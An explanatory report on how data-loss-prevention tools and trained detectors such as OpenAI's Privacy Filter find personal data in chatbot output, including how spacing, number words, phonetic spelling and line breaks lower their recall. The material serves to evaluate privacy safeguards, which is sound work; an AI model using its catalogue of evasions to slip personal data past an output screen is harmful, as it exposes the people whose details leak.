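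Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so the hashes of "202-555-0142" and "2025550142" don't match even though the number is the same. To recognise both, the software has to find where the number begins and ends, then convert it to a standard form before hashing.

Broadcom's *EDM results are not matching as expected for source data* describes a customer who wanted Symantec's software to recognise account numbers in several formats but did not get the expected matches. The software first divides text into tokens and classifies each one by type. It removes punctuation from a token only if it has classified that token as a number.

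| Text in the message | How the software reads it |
|---|---|
| 98073272327 | One number |
| 94 06 77 76 419 | Five numbers |
| 921-915-262-92 | One word |
| $941,448,265,30 | Two numbers |

The software matches a stored eleven-digit account number only when the text contains it without spaces or hyphens. With spaces, the software looks up five short numbers, none of which is in the customer's table. With hyphens, it treats the account number as a word and leaves the hyphens in. Broadcom's engineers found no simple fix and suggested storing every account number several times, in one column for each format. Like regular expressions, this workaround requires somebody to think of each format in advance.

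Other products tolerate different variations. When Google's software scans for terms from a customer's list, it treats punctuation as spaces, so "Sam Johnson" also matches "Sam, Johnson" and "Sam (Johnson)", according to Google Cloud's *Google::Cloud::Dlp::V2::CustomInfoType*, a reference page for programmers. By the same rule, a stored "202-555-0142" should match "(202) 555-0142", but not "2025550142", which has no breaks, or a version with a space after every digit.

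Palo Alto Networks' *Enhanced Date Matching for EDM* describes an update that lets the company's exact data matching (EDM) software recognise 1/8/1975, 01/08/1975 and 01 Jan 1975 as the same date. But the company's *Supported EDM Data Set Formats* says the software still can't match a Chinese, Japanese or Korean phone number written with hyphens to the same number written without them. Exact data matching therefore tolerates only the changes its developers have programmed it to undo.

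### Counting shared fragments

A system that compares fragments doesn't need the whole value to match. Many such systems use n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive characters or words. The number 2025550142 contains eight three-digit sequences:

202, 025, 255, 555, 550, 501, 014, 142

If the software has stored these sequences, usually as hashes, it can count how many of them appear in a message. The table gives the count for each form of Dana's number.

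| Form | As written | Without spaces, hyphens or commas | With number words also converted to digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Spaced | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| In words | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Split | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Putting spaces between the digits prevents all eight matches, because the text no longer contains three digits in a row. Removing the spaces restores the matches. If the digits are written as words, removing the spaces produces text such as "twozerotwo", which has no digits to match, so the software also has to convert the words to digits. It must do this before it removes the spaces, or it may find "one" inside "phone".

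Splitting the number between sentences destroys only the two sequences that cross the break, 550 and 501, so software that counts these sequences can still find partial evidence of a number that a regular expression would miss completely.

For a phone number, though, a partial match is weak evidence. Only 1,000 three-digit sequences exist, so a page containing 1,000 random digits in a row would include about five of the eight in Dana's number by chance. An alarm that required six matches would catch the split version, but it would also go off on many long tables of figures.

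Longer sequences produce fewer chance matches but are easier to break. Dana's number contains only three eight-digit sequences, and a wrong digit anywhere from the third position to the eighth breaks all three. A document of 5,000 characters contains 4,993 eight-character sequences, and changing one character breaks at most eight of them. The software can therefore recognise a long document after small changes and still require far more matches than chance would produce.

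This is one reason why commercial fingerprinting tools set minimum lengths. According to Broadcom's *Data Loss Prevention IDM policy not doing partial matches*, Symantec needs at least 50 characters for an exact document match and 300 for a partial one, both counted after normalisation. Microsoft requires a template of at least 256 characters for a fingerprint in Purview. A short string of personal data such as "Dana Reyes, phone 202-555-0142" has only 30 characters.

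Broadcom's *What is the difference between 100% match and 'matched exactly'* explains that an exact match in Symantec's software requires the same file hash, length and file type. For partial matches, the customer chooses how much of a registered document must appear, from 10% to 90%. Partial matching can find a page copied from a contract into an email, but the customer has to register the contract first.

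### Fingerprints that survive rephrasing

Fingerprints made from sequences of words stop matching when someone rewrites a document. Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, made three changes to address this:

- The software may skip words when it forms a sequence, so an added or replaced word doesn't break every sequence around it.
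- It sorts the words in each sequence alphabetically, so their original order doesn't matter.
- It discards any sequence that also appears in the organisation's non-confidential documents, such as part of a standard disclaimer.

In their example, the confidential sentence is "Barack Obama invites Netanyahu for White House visit". A rewritten version ends with "Benjamin Netanyahu to visit the White House". The software drops common words such as "for" and reduces the others to their stems. The two sentences then share no sequence of three consecutive words. If the software may skip one word and then sorts the words in each sequence alphabetically, they share three sequences: "netanyahu visit white", "hous netanyahu visit" and "hous netanyahu white".

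The researchers compared their method with ordinary fingerprinting in three tests. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen confidential document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Ordinary fingerprints, best AUC | Extended fingerprints, best AUC |
|---|---|---|
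| Short passages with every third word replaced by a synonym, inside other news articles | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| Passages from unregistered articles on the confidential topic | 0.842 | 0.963 |
| Book passages that people had rewritten | 0.923 | 0.986 |

In the synonym test, the improvement came almost entirely from discarding sequences found in harmless documents. The method scored 0.9999 even without skipping or sorting. Skipping mattered more when people had rewritten the text, raising the AUC from 0.941 with no skips to 0.986 with up to six. But it also produced about 20 times as many stored fingerprints, and the software processed text at about 15% of the speed.

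These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Shapira and colleagues tried about 3,000 combinations of settings in each test and reported a selection that included the best ones. But an organisation would have to choose its settings before seeing the leak.

The method also works poorly for identifiers, because sorting discards the order of the items. That helps with prose, where "visit the White House" and "White House visit" mean much the same thing. But if a phone number appears one digit at a time, sorting makes "0 1 4" and "4 1 0" identical.

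### Comparing fragments in order

Even software that doesn't sort its n-grams may ignore the order in which they appear in a message. Shu and colleagues (2016) give the example of the string "abcdefg", which contains the three-letter sequences abc, bcd, cde, def and efg. A message containing "efg", then "cde", then "abc", with other text between them, matches three of the five, although it contains nothing close to the original string.

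A DLP system can use sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare DNA. The software places the protected text beside the message and looks for the arrangement that matches the most items in the same order. It adds points for each match and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps.

Suppose each match adds two points and each skipped character subtracts one. Aligning 2025550142 with the spaced version of Dana's number gives ten matches and nine skipped spaces, for a score of 20 − 9 = 11 out of a possible 20. The software treats any unexpected character as a gap, so it doesn't need a rule about spaces.

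To find the best alignment, the software fills in a table with a row for each item in the protected text and a column for each item in the message. It calculates each cell's score from three neighbouring cells, which represent a match or mismatch, a gap in one text, and a gap in the other. It replaces negative scores with zero so that a new alignment can start anywhere, which lets it find one leaked page of a long document.

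Shu and colleagues' system aligns hashes of three-character sequences, not single characters, so the spaces in Dana's number would still prevent every match unless the software removed them first.

A full table would be too large for long documents, so the system keeps only a sample of the hashes. It slides a window of 100 items along each text and keeps the ten smallest hash values in each window. Because this choice depends only on nearby text, a copied passage yields nearly the same sample wherever it appears. If the sampled items on both sides of a gap match, the system treats the unsampled items between them as probable matches.

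On a collection of Enron emails, this kept about 12% of the items. Sampling both texts at that rate shrinks the table to about 1.5% of its full size. It would also leave only about one of the eight three-digit sequences in Dana's number, which is far too little evidence.

Shu and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that counts shared n-grams without considering their order. They used 50 Enron emails as the protected text in the first two tests below, and a one-kilobyte text in the third.

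| Change to the protected text | Alignment, recall | Unordered n-grams, recall |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress replaces every space with a plus sign | 100% | 63.8% |
| One byte in every eight becomes random | Over 80% | 0% |
| Only a fragment leaks, as short as 32 bytes | 100% | Not reported |

Alignment also produced fewer false alarms in the WordPress test, with a reported rate of 0.8% compared with 8.9%. Shu and colleagues define this rate as the share of alarms that are wrong, but they label both figures as results for content without a leak. It isn't clear whether they measured that share or the share of leak-free content that triggered an alarm.

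The alignment system also used shorter sequences than the baseline, three characters rather than eight. If every eighth byte of a text changes, every eight-character sequence contains a changed byte, but five in eight of the three-character sequences are unchanged. The baseline's score of 0% therefore follows largely from its sequence length. Shu and colleagues argue that short sequences cause too many false alarms unless the software considers their order. This is plausible, but the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from alignment.

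The fragment test doesn't extend to phone numbers either. A 32-byte fragment is about as long as Dana's whole record, and the scoring ignored any aligned stretch shorter than 16 items, so a ten-digit number is too short to count.

The system processed more than 400 megabits per second on a graphics card, but only when it sampled about 3% of the text. At 12%, roughly the sampling rate used in the email accuracy tests, the speed fell to 23 megabits per second. Newer hardware would be much faster, and a single chat response is tiny compared with a company's network traffic.

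Shu and colleagues designed the method for accidental leaks and exclude malicious insiders and strong encryption. They note that swapping parts of a text reduces the method's accuracy. Sorted fingerprints handle such reordering well but do poorly on the changes that this method handles well.

### Learning what confidential documents look like

Exact matching, fingerprints and alignment all need the protected content in advance, which for memorised data could mean indexing the model's training text. A classifier needs only examples of similar documents. In their survey *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments*, Gupta and Singh (2022) write that traditional fingerprinting can lose track of modified data, while statistical methods can identify sensitive documents even after extreme modification.

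Symantec announced its classifier in December 2010, in a press release titled *Vector Machine Learning is designed to overcome the limitations of current detection technologies*. Three researchers at the company then described a method of this kind in detail in *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (Hart, Manadhata and Johnson, 2011). They trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on secret and public documents from the same organisation.

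Their classifier records only which words a document contains, not how often or in what order they appear. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and labels the document secret if the total is above a threshold. Training selects weights that separate the secret examples from the public ones by as wide a margin as possible.

Classifiers trained on an organisation's secret and public documents worked badly on documents unrelated to the organisation. Ordinary words such as "policy" and "Afghanistan" could receive large weights because they appeared in the secret examples but not the public ones. Hart and colleagues found that 40% of their classifiers were biased towards the secret label. They also questioned whether an organisation could describe everything that isn't secret.

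The researchers therefore added 10,000 Wikipedia articles to the training set as examples of harmless text, without adding any new words to the classifier's vocabulary. From these articles, the classifier learned that many of the words it had linked to secret documents were common elsewhere. It also began to miss more secret documents, so they adjusted the threshold to compensate.

A second classifier then checked the results and sorted documents as secret, public or unrelated to the organisation. It used additional measurements, including the share of a document's rarer words that did not appear in any secret training document. For files from the military contractor DynCorp, this share averaged 54% for secret documents and 96% for unrelated ones.

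On average, the complete system missed 1.6% of secret documents. It wrongly flagged 0.46% of the organisations' public documents and almost no unrelated ones. Its false discovery rate, which is 100% minus its precision, was 0.47%.

Like precision, the false discovery rate depends on the base rate. The two error rates give 0.47% only if secret and public documents are equally common. If an organisation sent out 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 were secret and the rest were its public documents, the system would find 984 of the secret ones and wrongly flag about 455 public ones, so about 32% of its alarms would be wrong. That share would be smaller if most of the traffic were unrelated to the organisation, since the system almost never flagged such text.

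The collections were also small and sometimes artificial. The DynCorp set contained 23 private documents, and another was a single Mormon handbook split into 1,000-word passages. For Google, the researchers treated posts from its product blogs as private documents and posts from its public relations blogs as public ones. These tests show that a classifier can learn to distinguish two kinds of writing, but a real company's secrets may be much more varied.

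### One phone number in a chat reply

A document classifier is both value-agnostic and format-independent, but it can still be almost useless for finding Dana's phone number.

The format of Dana's number has little effect on the score from Hart and colleagues' classifier, mainly because the classifier has no weight for a number that never appeared in its training documents. Replacing the number with any other unfamiliar number would leave the score unchanged. Writing it in words would add only "two", "zero", "five", "one" and "four", which appear in all sorts of harmless text.

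Longer replies make the problem worse. If a 200-word reply about plumbing ends with a private phone number, nearly all the words that determine its score are about plumbing. Shapira and colleagues likewise object that a classifier can't find a confidential passage in a longer document that is mostly harmless. A document classifier might help if a model reproduced an entire internal memo, because the memo's vocabulary would dominate the response.

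Even a correct alarm would not show which words to remove. Hart and colleagues listed as open questions what in a document is confidential and whether software could highlight or redact it. To mask a phone number and leave the rest of the answer intact, an output screen has to label individual spans, as context detectors do.

Some DLP products use a trained model to examine the words around a possible identifier, but only after a pattern has found it. *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis* (Weaver, Shen and Johnson) describes such a system at Cloudflare. When a pattern matches, the software removes the matched text and converts the surrounding words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It then looks for similar contexts among matches that the customer's administrators have marked as correct or incorrect, and raises or lowers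 its confidence in the match accordingly.

In a test on Cloudflare employees' traffic, the system handled matches it hadn't seen before well, although Weaver and colleagues give no accuracy figures. It typically adds about 400 milliseconds to a request that contains a match and nothing to one that doesn't, because the model runs only when a pattern matches. So the model can reject a part number that looks like a phone number, but it can't find Dana's number written in words.

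## How does a trained model recognise a personal value from its context?

Context detectors score every token using the words on both sides of it, whether or not the token matches a pattern. OpenAI has published the design of one such detector, Privacy Filter, and tests of how much the model depends on the surrounding words.

### From text to 33 scores

Privacy Filter began as a small generative language model, similar in design to OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Such a model predicts each token from the earlier ones only. In "202-555-0142 is Dana's phone number", it would process the digits without information from the word "phone". OpenAI removed this restriction so that the model could use the text on both sides of each token. It also replaced the last layer, which scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, with one that scores 33 labels for the current token. OpenAI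 then trained the converted model on labelled examples.

The labels cover eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels:

- Begin, for the first token of a span
- Inside, for any token in the middle
- End, for the last token
- Single, for a span of just one token.

That makes 32 labels. The 33rd, Outside, is for background text.

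The model represents each token as a list of 640 numbers, which it updates in eight successive layers. In each layer, a token can draw on at most 128 tokens before it and 128 after it, so over eight layers a clue can in principle affect how a value is labelled up to 1,024 tokens away. Privacy Filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but in a document of that length most of the text does not affect any given label.

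The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. Each layer contains 128 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and selects four per token. This reduces computation enough for the model to run on a laptop.

### Turning scores into spans

The simplest method, giving each token its highest-scoring label, can produce broken spans. Suppose the text "Call 202-555-0142" consists of four tokens, and the model gives them these scores for Outside and the four phone labels. The scores are invented, and the highest in each row is in bold.

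| Token | Outside | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | **5** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 202 | 1 | **4** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| -555 | **3** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| -0142 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Taking the highest-scoring label for each token gives the sequence Outside, Begin, Outside, End, with a total of 16. Because Outside falls between Begin and End, the labels describe two incomplete phone numbers. Software that masked only the tokens labelled Begin or End would leave "-555" visible.

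Privacy Filter therefore chooses the best permitted label sequence for the whole text. After Begin or Inside, the next label must be Inside or End in the same category. After Outside, End or Single, it must be Outside, Begin or Single. The sequence can't start in the middle of a span or stop before a span has ended.

The filter finds the best sequence with the Viterbi algorithm, which works through the text from left to right. For each possible label on each token, it keeps the highest total of any permitted sequence that ends with that label there.

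| Token | Outside | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 5 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 202 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| -555 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| -0142 | 11 | – | – | **15** | 12 |

For example, the label Inside on "-555" can follow only Begin or Inside on "202", which have totals of 9 and 2. The algorithm adds the token's own score of 2 to the higher total, which makes 11. On the last token, the best total is 15, for End. Tracing back the choices that led to it gives Outside, Begin, Inside, End, which marks a complete phone number. The decoder labels "-555" as Inside, even though Outside scores one point higher on that token, because Inside is part of the sequence with the best total.

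With 33 labels, a text of 100 tokens has about 10¹⁵² possible label sequences, but the decoder needs to compare at most 33 × 33, or 1,089, pairs of labels for each new token. It can repair a gap in a span that the model has mostly recognised. If the model gives every part of a number a low score for the phone labels, the decoder has no partial span to repair.

### Trading precision for recall

Users can also adjust the decoder to make it more or less willing to mark spans. Software Mansion's *Interface*, a reference page for programmers who use Privacy Filter in the company's software, lists six settings. Each adds points to a sequence, or subtracts them, whenever the sequence makes a particular kind of step:

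- staying in background text
- moving from background text into a span
- continuing a span
- ending a span
- returning from a span to background text
- going straight from one span to another.

All six are zero by default. Suppose an operator adds two points for each step that stays in background text. In the example above, labelling all four tokens Outside scores 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10 without the change. The three steps between those tokens now add six points, and the new total of 16 exceeds the 15 for the phone number, so the filter misses the number. A negative value penalises long stretches of background, so more doubtful candidates become spans, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

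Anyone changing the settings should check the effect on sample text, because Software Mansion's page describes them inconsistently. Its general rule is that positive values encourage a step, but according to its note on moving into a span, lower values make that step more likely.

The file list on OpenAI's *privacy-filter* download page shows that the settings are in a small file separate from the model, so users can change them without retraining it. For *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), Tonic.ai, which sells a competing detector, tried 30 combinations of two of the settings. On four short texts containing 15 personal items, the most aggressive settings found 14 of them. But the filter then marked five times as many spans as before, and labelled words such as "our", "please" and "wholesale" as the names of private people. This suggests that the decoder settings can recover missed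 items only by also marking many ordinary words, though a competitor's test on four examples of the filter's failures can't establish typical error rates.

### Taggers, label matching and prompts

Privacy Filter and Presidio's name recogniser are both named-entity taggers, which label words as people, places or organisations. *SurrogateShield* (2026) traces the development of these taggers from statistical models with hand-crafted features to neural networks and then transformers, the design behind today's language models.

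Taggers are fast, but each can find only the categories it was trained on. Good training data can matter more than a flexible design. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) reports that a tagger with fixed labels scored an F1 of 88.2% on human-annotated text in seven languages, compared with 69.1% for GLiNER2, a more flexible model, and 61.4% for Presidio. The new tagger's training data included human-annotated collections converted to its own labels, which may also have prepared it better for the test's conventions.

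GLiNER models take the wanted labels as part of the input. The design comes from Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*. A user might supply the labels "person" and "phone number" together with "Dana Reyes, phone 202-555-0142". The model computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each label and for every possible span of up to 12 words. Ignoring punctuation, Dana's record has four words and therefore ten possible spans, from single words to the whole text. The model compares each span with each label, which gives 20 scores, using the formula

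score = σ(S · q)

Here S is the vector for the span and q is the vector for the label. Their dot product, S · q, is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The function σ converts the dot product to a score between 0 and 1; for example, 2 becomes 0.88 and −1 becomes 0.27. The model keeps spans that score above 0.5, and when two overlap, it normally keeps the one with the higher score.

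Zaratiana and colleagues trained the model on about 45,000 passages in which ChatGPT had marked 13,000 types of entity, so that it could match labels it had never seen. The 12-word limit on an entity's length could matter for altered data, because a 16-digit card number spelled out digit by digit exceeds it, though a ten-digit phone number fits.

Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, adapted a later version to 42 types of personal data. On SPY, a collection of synthetic legal and medical questions, its average F1 was 47%, compared with 37% for Privacy Filter. But Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured Privacy Filter at about 46% on larger samples of the same collection. The two results for Privacy Filter differ by about 9 points, nearly as much as GLiNER2-PII's reported 10-point advantage. SPY also counts only the details of the person asking the question,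 so correctly detecting a doctor's name is scored as a false alarm.

A third option is to ask a general language model to list the personal data in a text, which requires a description of what to look for but no labelled examples. In *ASIRF*, Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) gave ten open models definitions suited to each text's subject and asked them to extract matching values. They tested two versions of this procedure on eight datasets. At least one version had higher recall than Privacy Filter in 68 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset.

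Much of that advantage came from the choice of categories. Two of the datasets describe fictional organisations and include categories such as "Temporal Clearance Level", for which Privacy Filter has no label. On PII-Masking-300k, whose categories largely match its own, Privacy Filter found 80% of the items and the best prompted model found 83%. Prompting was also slow, with one representative model averaging five seconds per text. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured a median of 0.17 seconds for Privacy Filter on chat messages, 0.08 for a GLiNER model from NVIDIA and 0.02 for a small tagger of their own. The two studies used different hardware and texts, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

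Prompted models can also detect altered data but report it in a form that doesn't match the text. Uppala asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to copy out each personal item exactly, then searched the original text for the copies. If a model finds Dana's number written in words but reports it as 202-555-0142, that search fails and the software can't locate the text to mask. An operator who only wanted to block the whole response could still use the answer. GPT-4o did better than Privacy Filter on SPY's medical questions, with an F1 of 70% against 46%, but worse on AI4Privacy, a synthetic collection with more regular formats, where it scored 54% against 86%.

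### Detectors that use a model's activations

A language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. These can contain information about personal data that the model doesn't reliably express in its answers. Some detectors therefore apply a small classifier, called a probe, to the activations.

The AI company Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, put such a detector into use in 2025 to screen messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how it works:

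1. The software passes the message, in sections of up to 128 tokens, through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. This is a separate, smaller model that runs alongside the one answering the user.
2. It takes the activations for each token from the end of the model's 12th layer.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to separate activations into recognisable concepts, converts them into 32,768 features, of which only a few are active for any one token.
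4. A classifier uses these features to label the token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

The researchers trained the probe only on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' personal data, and then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. It reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when they prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. The probe also cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompting larger models that performed about as well.

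However, Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller model, as an ordinary tagger on the same synthetic data. It matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are still useful because a company already running the model that supplies the activations can add new ones with little extra computation. Goodfire's main comparisons don't isolate reformatted or encoded values, so they don't show whether activations are less sensitive to format than text is.

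A probe also needs information about where in the text each activation came from. *Speculative Probing* (2026) inserted passages containing personal data into half of a set of long documents and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B, another open model, to identify those documents. A probe that used a single combined vector for the whole document was right 72% of the time, while two that took account of position were right on all 100 test documents. However, the inserted passages came from a different collection from the rest of the text, so the probes may have learned to recognise the change of subject or style as well as the personal data.

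### How much the clue matters

OpenAI generated simple English examples in three versions to measure how much Privacy Filter relies on context clues. In 1,181 examples, the clue came immediately before the value, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In another 1,179, it came immediately after, as in "442 222 47571 is my home landline number". The remaining 1,200 contained only the value. The table shows recall for each version.

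| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or other secret | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Web address | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Overall | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

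When the context gave no clue, the filter missed about two thirds of the phone numbers. If the categories were about equal in size, each phone figure is based on roughly 150 examples, too many for chance to explain such large differences.

Elsewhere in the model card, OpenAI gives a recall of 95.6% instead of 86.3% for what appears to be the same 1,181 English examples, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The comparison between the three versions is probably more reliable than any single percentage, since OpenAI reports their results together.

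A clue after the number helped much less than one before it, which is surprising because Privacy Filter can use text in both directions. This may be partly because the model first learned language by predicting each token from the text before it, and OpenAI let it use later text only when converting it into a detector. Sentences that begin with a phone number may also have been rare in its training data.

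A detector isn't always wrong to miss a personal value when the surrounding text gives no clue to what it is. A person who saw only "442 222 47571" might not be sure it was a phone number. Hsu and Berlin allow for this uncertainty in their own detector's rules. A string of digits counts as a bank account number only if supporting words accompany it, and a valid card number doesn't count as a card number if the text introduces it as an order number.

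A chatbot's answer can also lack context. If a user asks for Dana's phone number and the model replies "202-555-0142", only the question shows whose number it is. Output screening that passes only the response to the detector would remove that clue precisely when the user is looking for someone's number. Including the question might help, although OpenAI didn't test this. OpenAI does acknowledge in its release announcement that the filter makes mistakes when context is limited, especially in short texts.

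By contrast, the filter found 96.2% of email addresses with no clue, only slightly fewer than with one. An email address contains an @ sign and a domain name, which few other strings do. Hsu and Berlin likewise treat the format of an email address as often enough to identify it. They compared their tagger, Privacy Filter and two GLiNER models on two benchmarks, after adjusting each detector to raise false alarms on no more than 0.1% of real chat conversations. All four found at least 98% of the email addresses. In AI4Privacy, the three detectors with a matching category found between 57% and 98% of the card numbers.

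This makes email a poor test of whether a detector uses context. A high score may only mean that the model has learned roughly the pattern a regular expression would contain.

### When the context is misleading

OpenAI also tested 178 examples in which nearby words described personal data as something else. In one, a gift card number follows the words "This is a dice-roll sequence". In another, the writer asks for a schedule to be sent to "my personal email address below", then introduces the address as the title of a painting. Privacy Filter found 68.7% of the personal data in these examples, with a precision of 72.8%.

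Some of the misses are hard to call errors. OpenAI designed the examples so that a reader could still tell that the value might be personal, and with the email address a reader can. But nothing in the dice-roll sentence reveals a card number, so a detector that used context properly would not flag it. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for each category, so the 68.7% combines cases where the filter should have ignored the misleading words with cases where it was reasonable to rely on them.

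The two tests together show that Privacy Filter uses both format and context. Removing the contextual clue cut its recall for phone numbers from 92% to 32%, but it still found nearly all the email addresses that appeared alone, where it had only their format to go on. An unfamiliar format can therefore make it less likely to recognise a value.

Other context detectors also rely on learned formats, sometimes too heavily. Hsu and Berlin describe a French sentence stating that someone's driving licence number is IP8QGH7J85. A GLiNER2 model labelled the number an IP address, perhaps because it begins with "IP".

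Training data can encourage such mistakes. In AI4Privacy, for example, the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is labelled "passport number", although it doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin used a language model to relabel the dataset under rules that required supporting context. For five types of identifier, including passports and card numbers, the relabelling removed between 59% and 86% of the combined cases. Only 0.24% of the removed examples contained a word or phrase naming the type of identifier. A detector trained on the original labels would have to guess the type from the format.

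The choice of labels also changes the scores. The same predictions from Hsu and Berlin's tagger caught 92% of Social Security numbers under the new labels but only 24% under the original ones. The new labels aren't definitive either, since two other language models' answers matched them in only about 70% of a sample of the dropped cases. A detector may still score low on a benchmark like this because it doesn't guess, or high because it learned the benchmark's formats.

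To train Privacy Filter to recognise more formats, OpenAI took personal values from public datasets, generated variants of them and inserted these into natural sentences. This should help with the kinds of variation that OpenAI included, but its own tests still showed lower recall for some unusual formats. If Dana's number is written in words, the filter loses the familiar grouping of digits and has to rely more on the word "phone" before it. A bare reply containing the number in digits keeps the grouping but lacks that clue.

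## How much reformatted personal data do the detectors catch?

In OpenAI's own tests, Privacy Filter found about two thirds of personal values with spaced-out characters or digits written as words. It found more than 90% when only a small part of the value was altered. Results for other detectors are hard to compare with these because each test defines altered data differently.

### Nine kinds of alteration

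OpenAI listed formats that might make personal data hard to recognise, then prompted large language models to write example sentences in each. Most of the published samples keep a context clue, such as "my personal cell number is". OpenAI did not train Privacy Filter on text generated this way.

| Alteration | Published sample | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | An access token with spaces scattered through it | 270 | 69.9% | 63.1% |
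| Digits in words | A phone number beginning "two six eight" | 156 | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Phonetic alphabet | An email address beginning "charlie.oscar.lima.echo" | 115 | 27.3% | 69.4% |
| Line breaks | An email address spread over several lines | 219 | 45.3% | 81.2% |
| Look-alike symbols | A surname with one substituted letter | 247 | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| Emoji for part of a name or handle | "luna", a moon emoji, then "beam" | 31 | 90.6% | 93.5% |
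| Very short names | J. Lin | 24 | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| Emoji for a whole word | A road emoji in a street address | 46 | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| "At" or "dot" in words or brackets | A web address beginning "www[dot]" | 85 | 56.1% | 97.6% |

Dana's number with spaces would belong in the first row, and her number in words in the second.

Recall was lowest for alterations that affect the whole value. A phone number written out in words has none of its usual digit groups, whereas a name with one letter swapped for a look-alike keeps most of its normal spelling. The three lowest recall figures are too close to rank, because chance could produce a six-point gap in groups of this size.

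If each example contained one value, the filter missed about 100 of the 270 spaced values and 51 of the 156 values with digits written as words. These counts are approximate. No whole number of hits out of 270 gives 63.1%, so OpenAI must have counted something other than one value per example. It doesn't state whether it scored tokens or complete values in this test. If it scored tokens, some misses may be fragments of numbers that the filter otherwise masked.

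The rows are also hard to compare because they contain different kinds of data. Only email and web addresses can have "at" or "dot" spelled out, and in the experiment on context clues, Privacy Filter found at least 94% of these in their normal form when a clue came first. The 97.6% may be due as much to the type of data as to any ability to handle the format. The sample for unusual spacing is an access token, and the filter found only 71% of passwords and other secrets even without odd spacing. If the spacing examples include many secrets, the spaces may have lowered detection less than one would infer from the 63.1%.

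The loss is clearer for digits written as words. The filter's recall on these values was 67.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. Most of them are probably phone numbers, account numbers or dates, and recall for each of those types was much higher, between 89% and 100%, when the values were in their normal form with a clue before them. A more exact measurement would test the same values in the same sentences, once in plain form and once altered.

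### Wrong label, right text

The filter's precision varied even more than its recall. On text spelled in the phonetic alphabet, nearly three quarters of its marks were wrong by OpenAI's scoring. If each example contained one value, that would be about 80 correct marks and 210 false ones. OpenAI attributes the low precision to code words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", which are also first names.

Many of these errors would do little harm in an output screen. If the code words spell out an email address, a filter that masks "charlie" as a name still hides part of the address. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a LinkedIn profile address is split over several lines. Privacy Filter labeled "marissa" and "carter-1987" as the names of private people. The correct label was a web address, so both count as false alarms, but masking them would hide the part of the address that identifies the profile's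 owner.

OpenAI built these examples around personal data, but most of a chatbot's responses contain none, so the low precision doesn't show how much harmless text the filter would mask in them. The recall figures may also understate how much personal data the filter would mask, if OpenAI counted a value as missed when the filter found it but gave it the wrong label.

### How much would a pattern filter have found?

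OpenAI didn't run a pattern filter on the same sentences, so its results don't directly show how many of the values missed by a pattern filter would be caught by Privacy Filter. The results come closest to showing this for digits written as words. A pattern for numerals finds almost none of these, so it would have missed almost all of the about 105 values that Privacy Filter found.

The gain would be smaller over a filter that allows optional separators and number words, which might catch most phone numbers that are spaced out or written in words. A few more rules would cover "at" and "dot" in email addresses. Privacy Filter should have a clearer advantage on names with altered letters or on spaced-out passwords, which have no standard length or grouping.

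### Shortened and masked values in 25 languages

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, 40 in each of 25 languages. The records contain 51 types of personal information, from phone numbers to religion and trade-union membership. The main score counts a detection as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the right text. A stricter score requires the exact boundaries.

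| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| GLiNER | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 51.2% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 60.2% |

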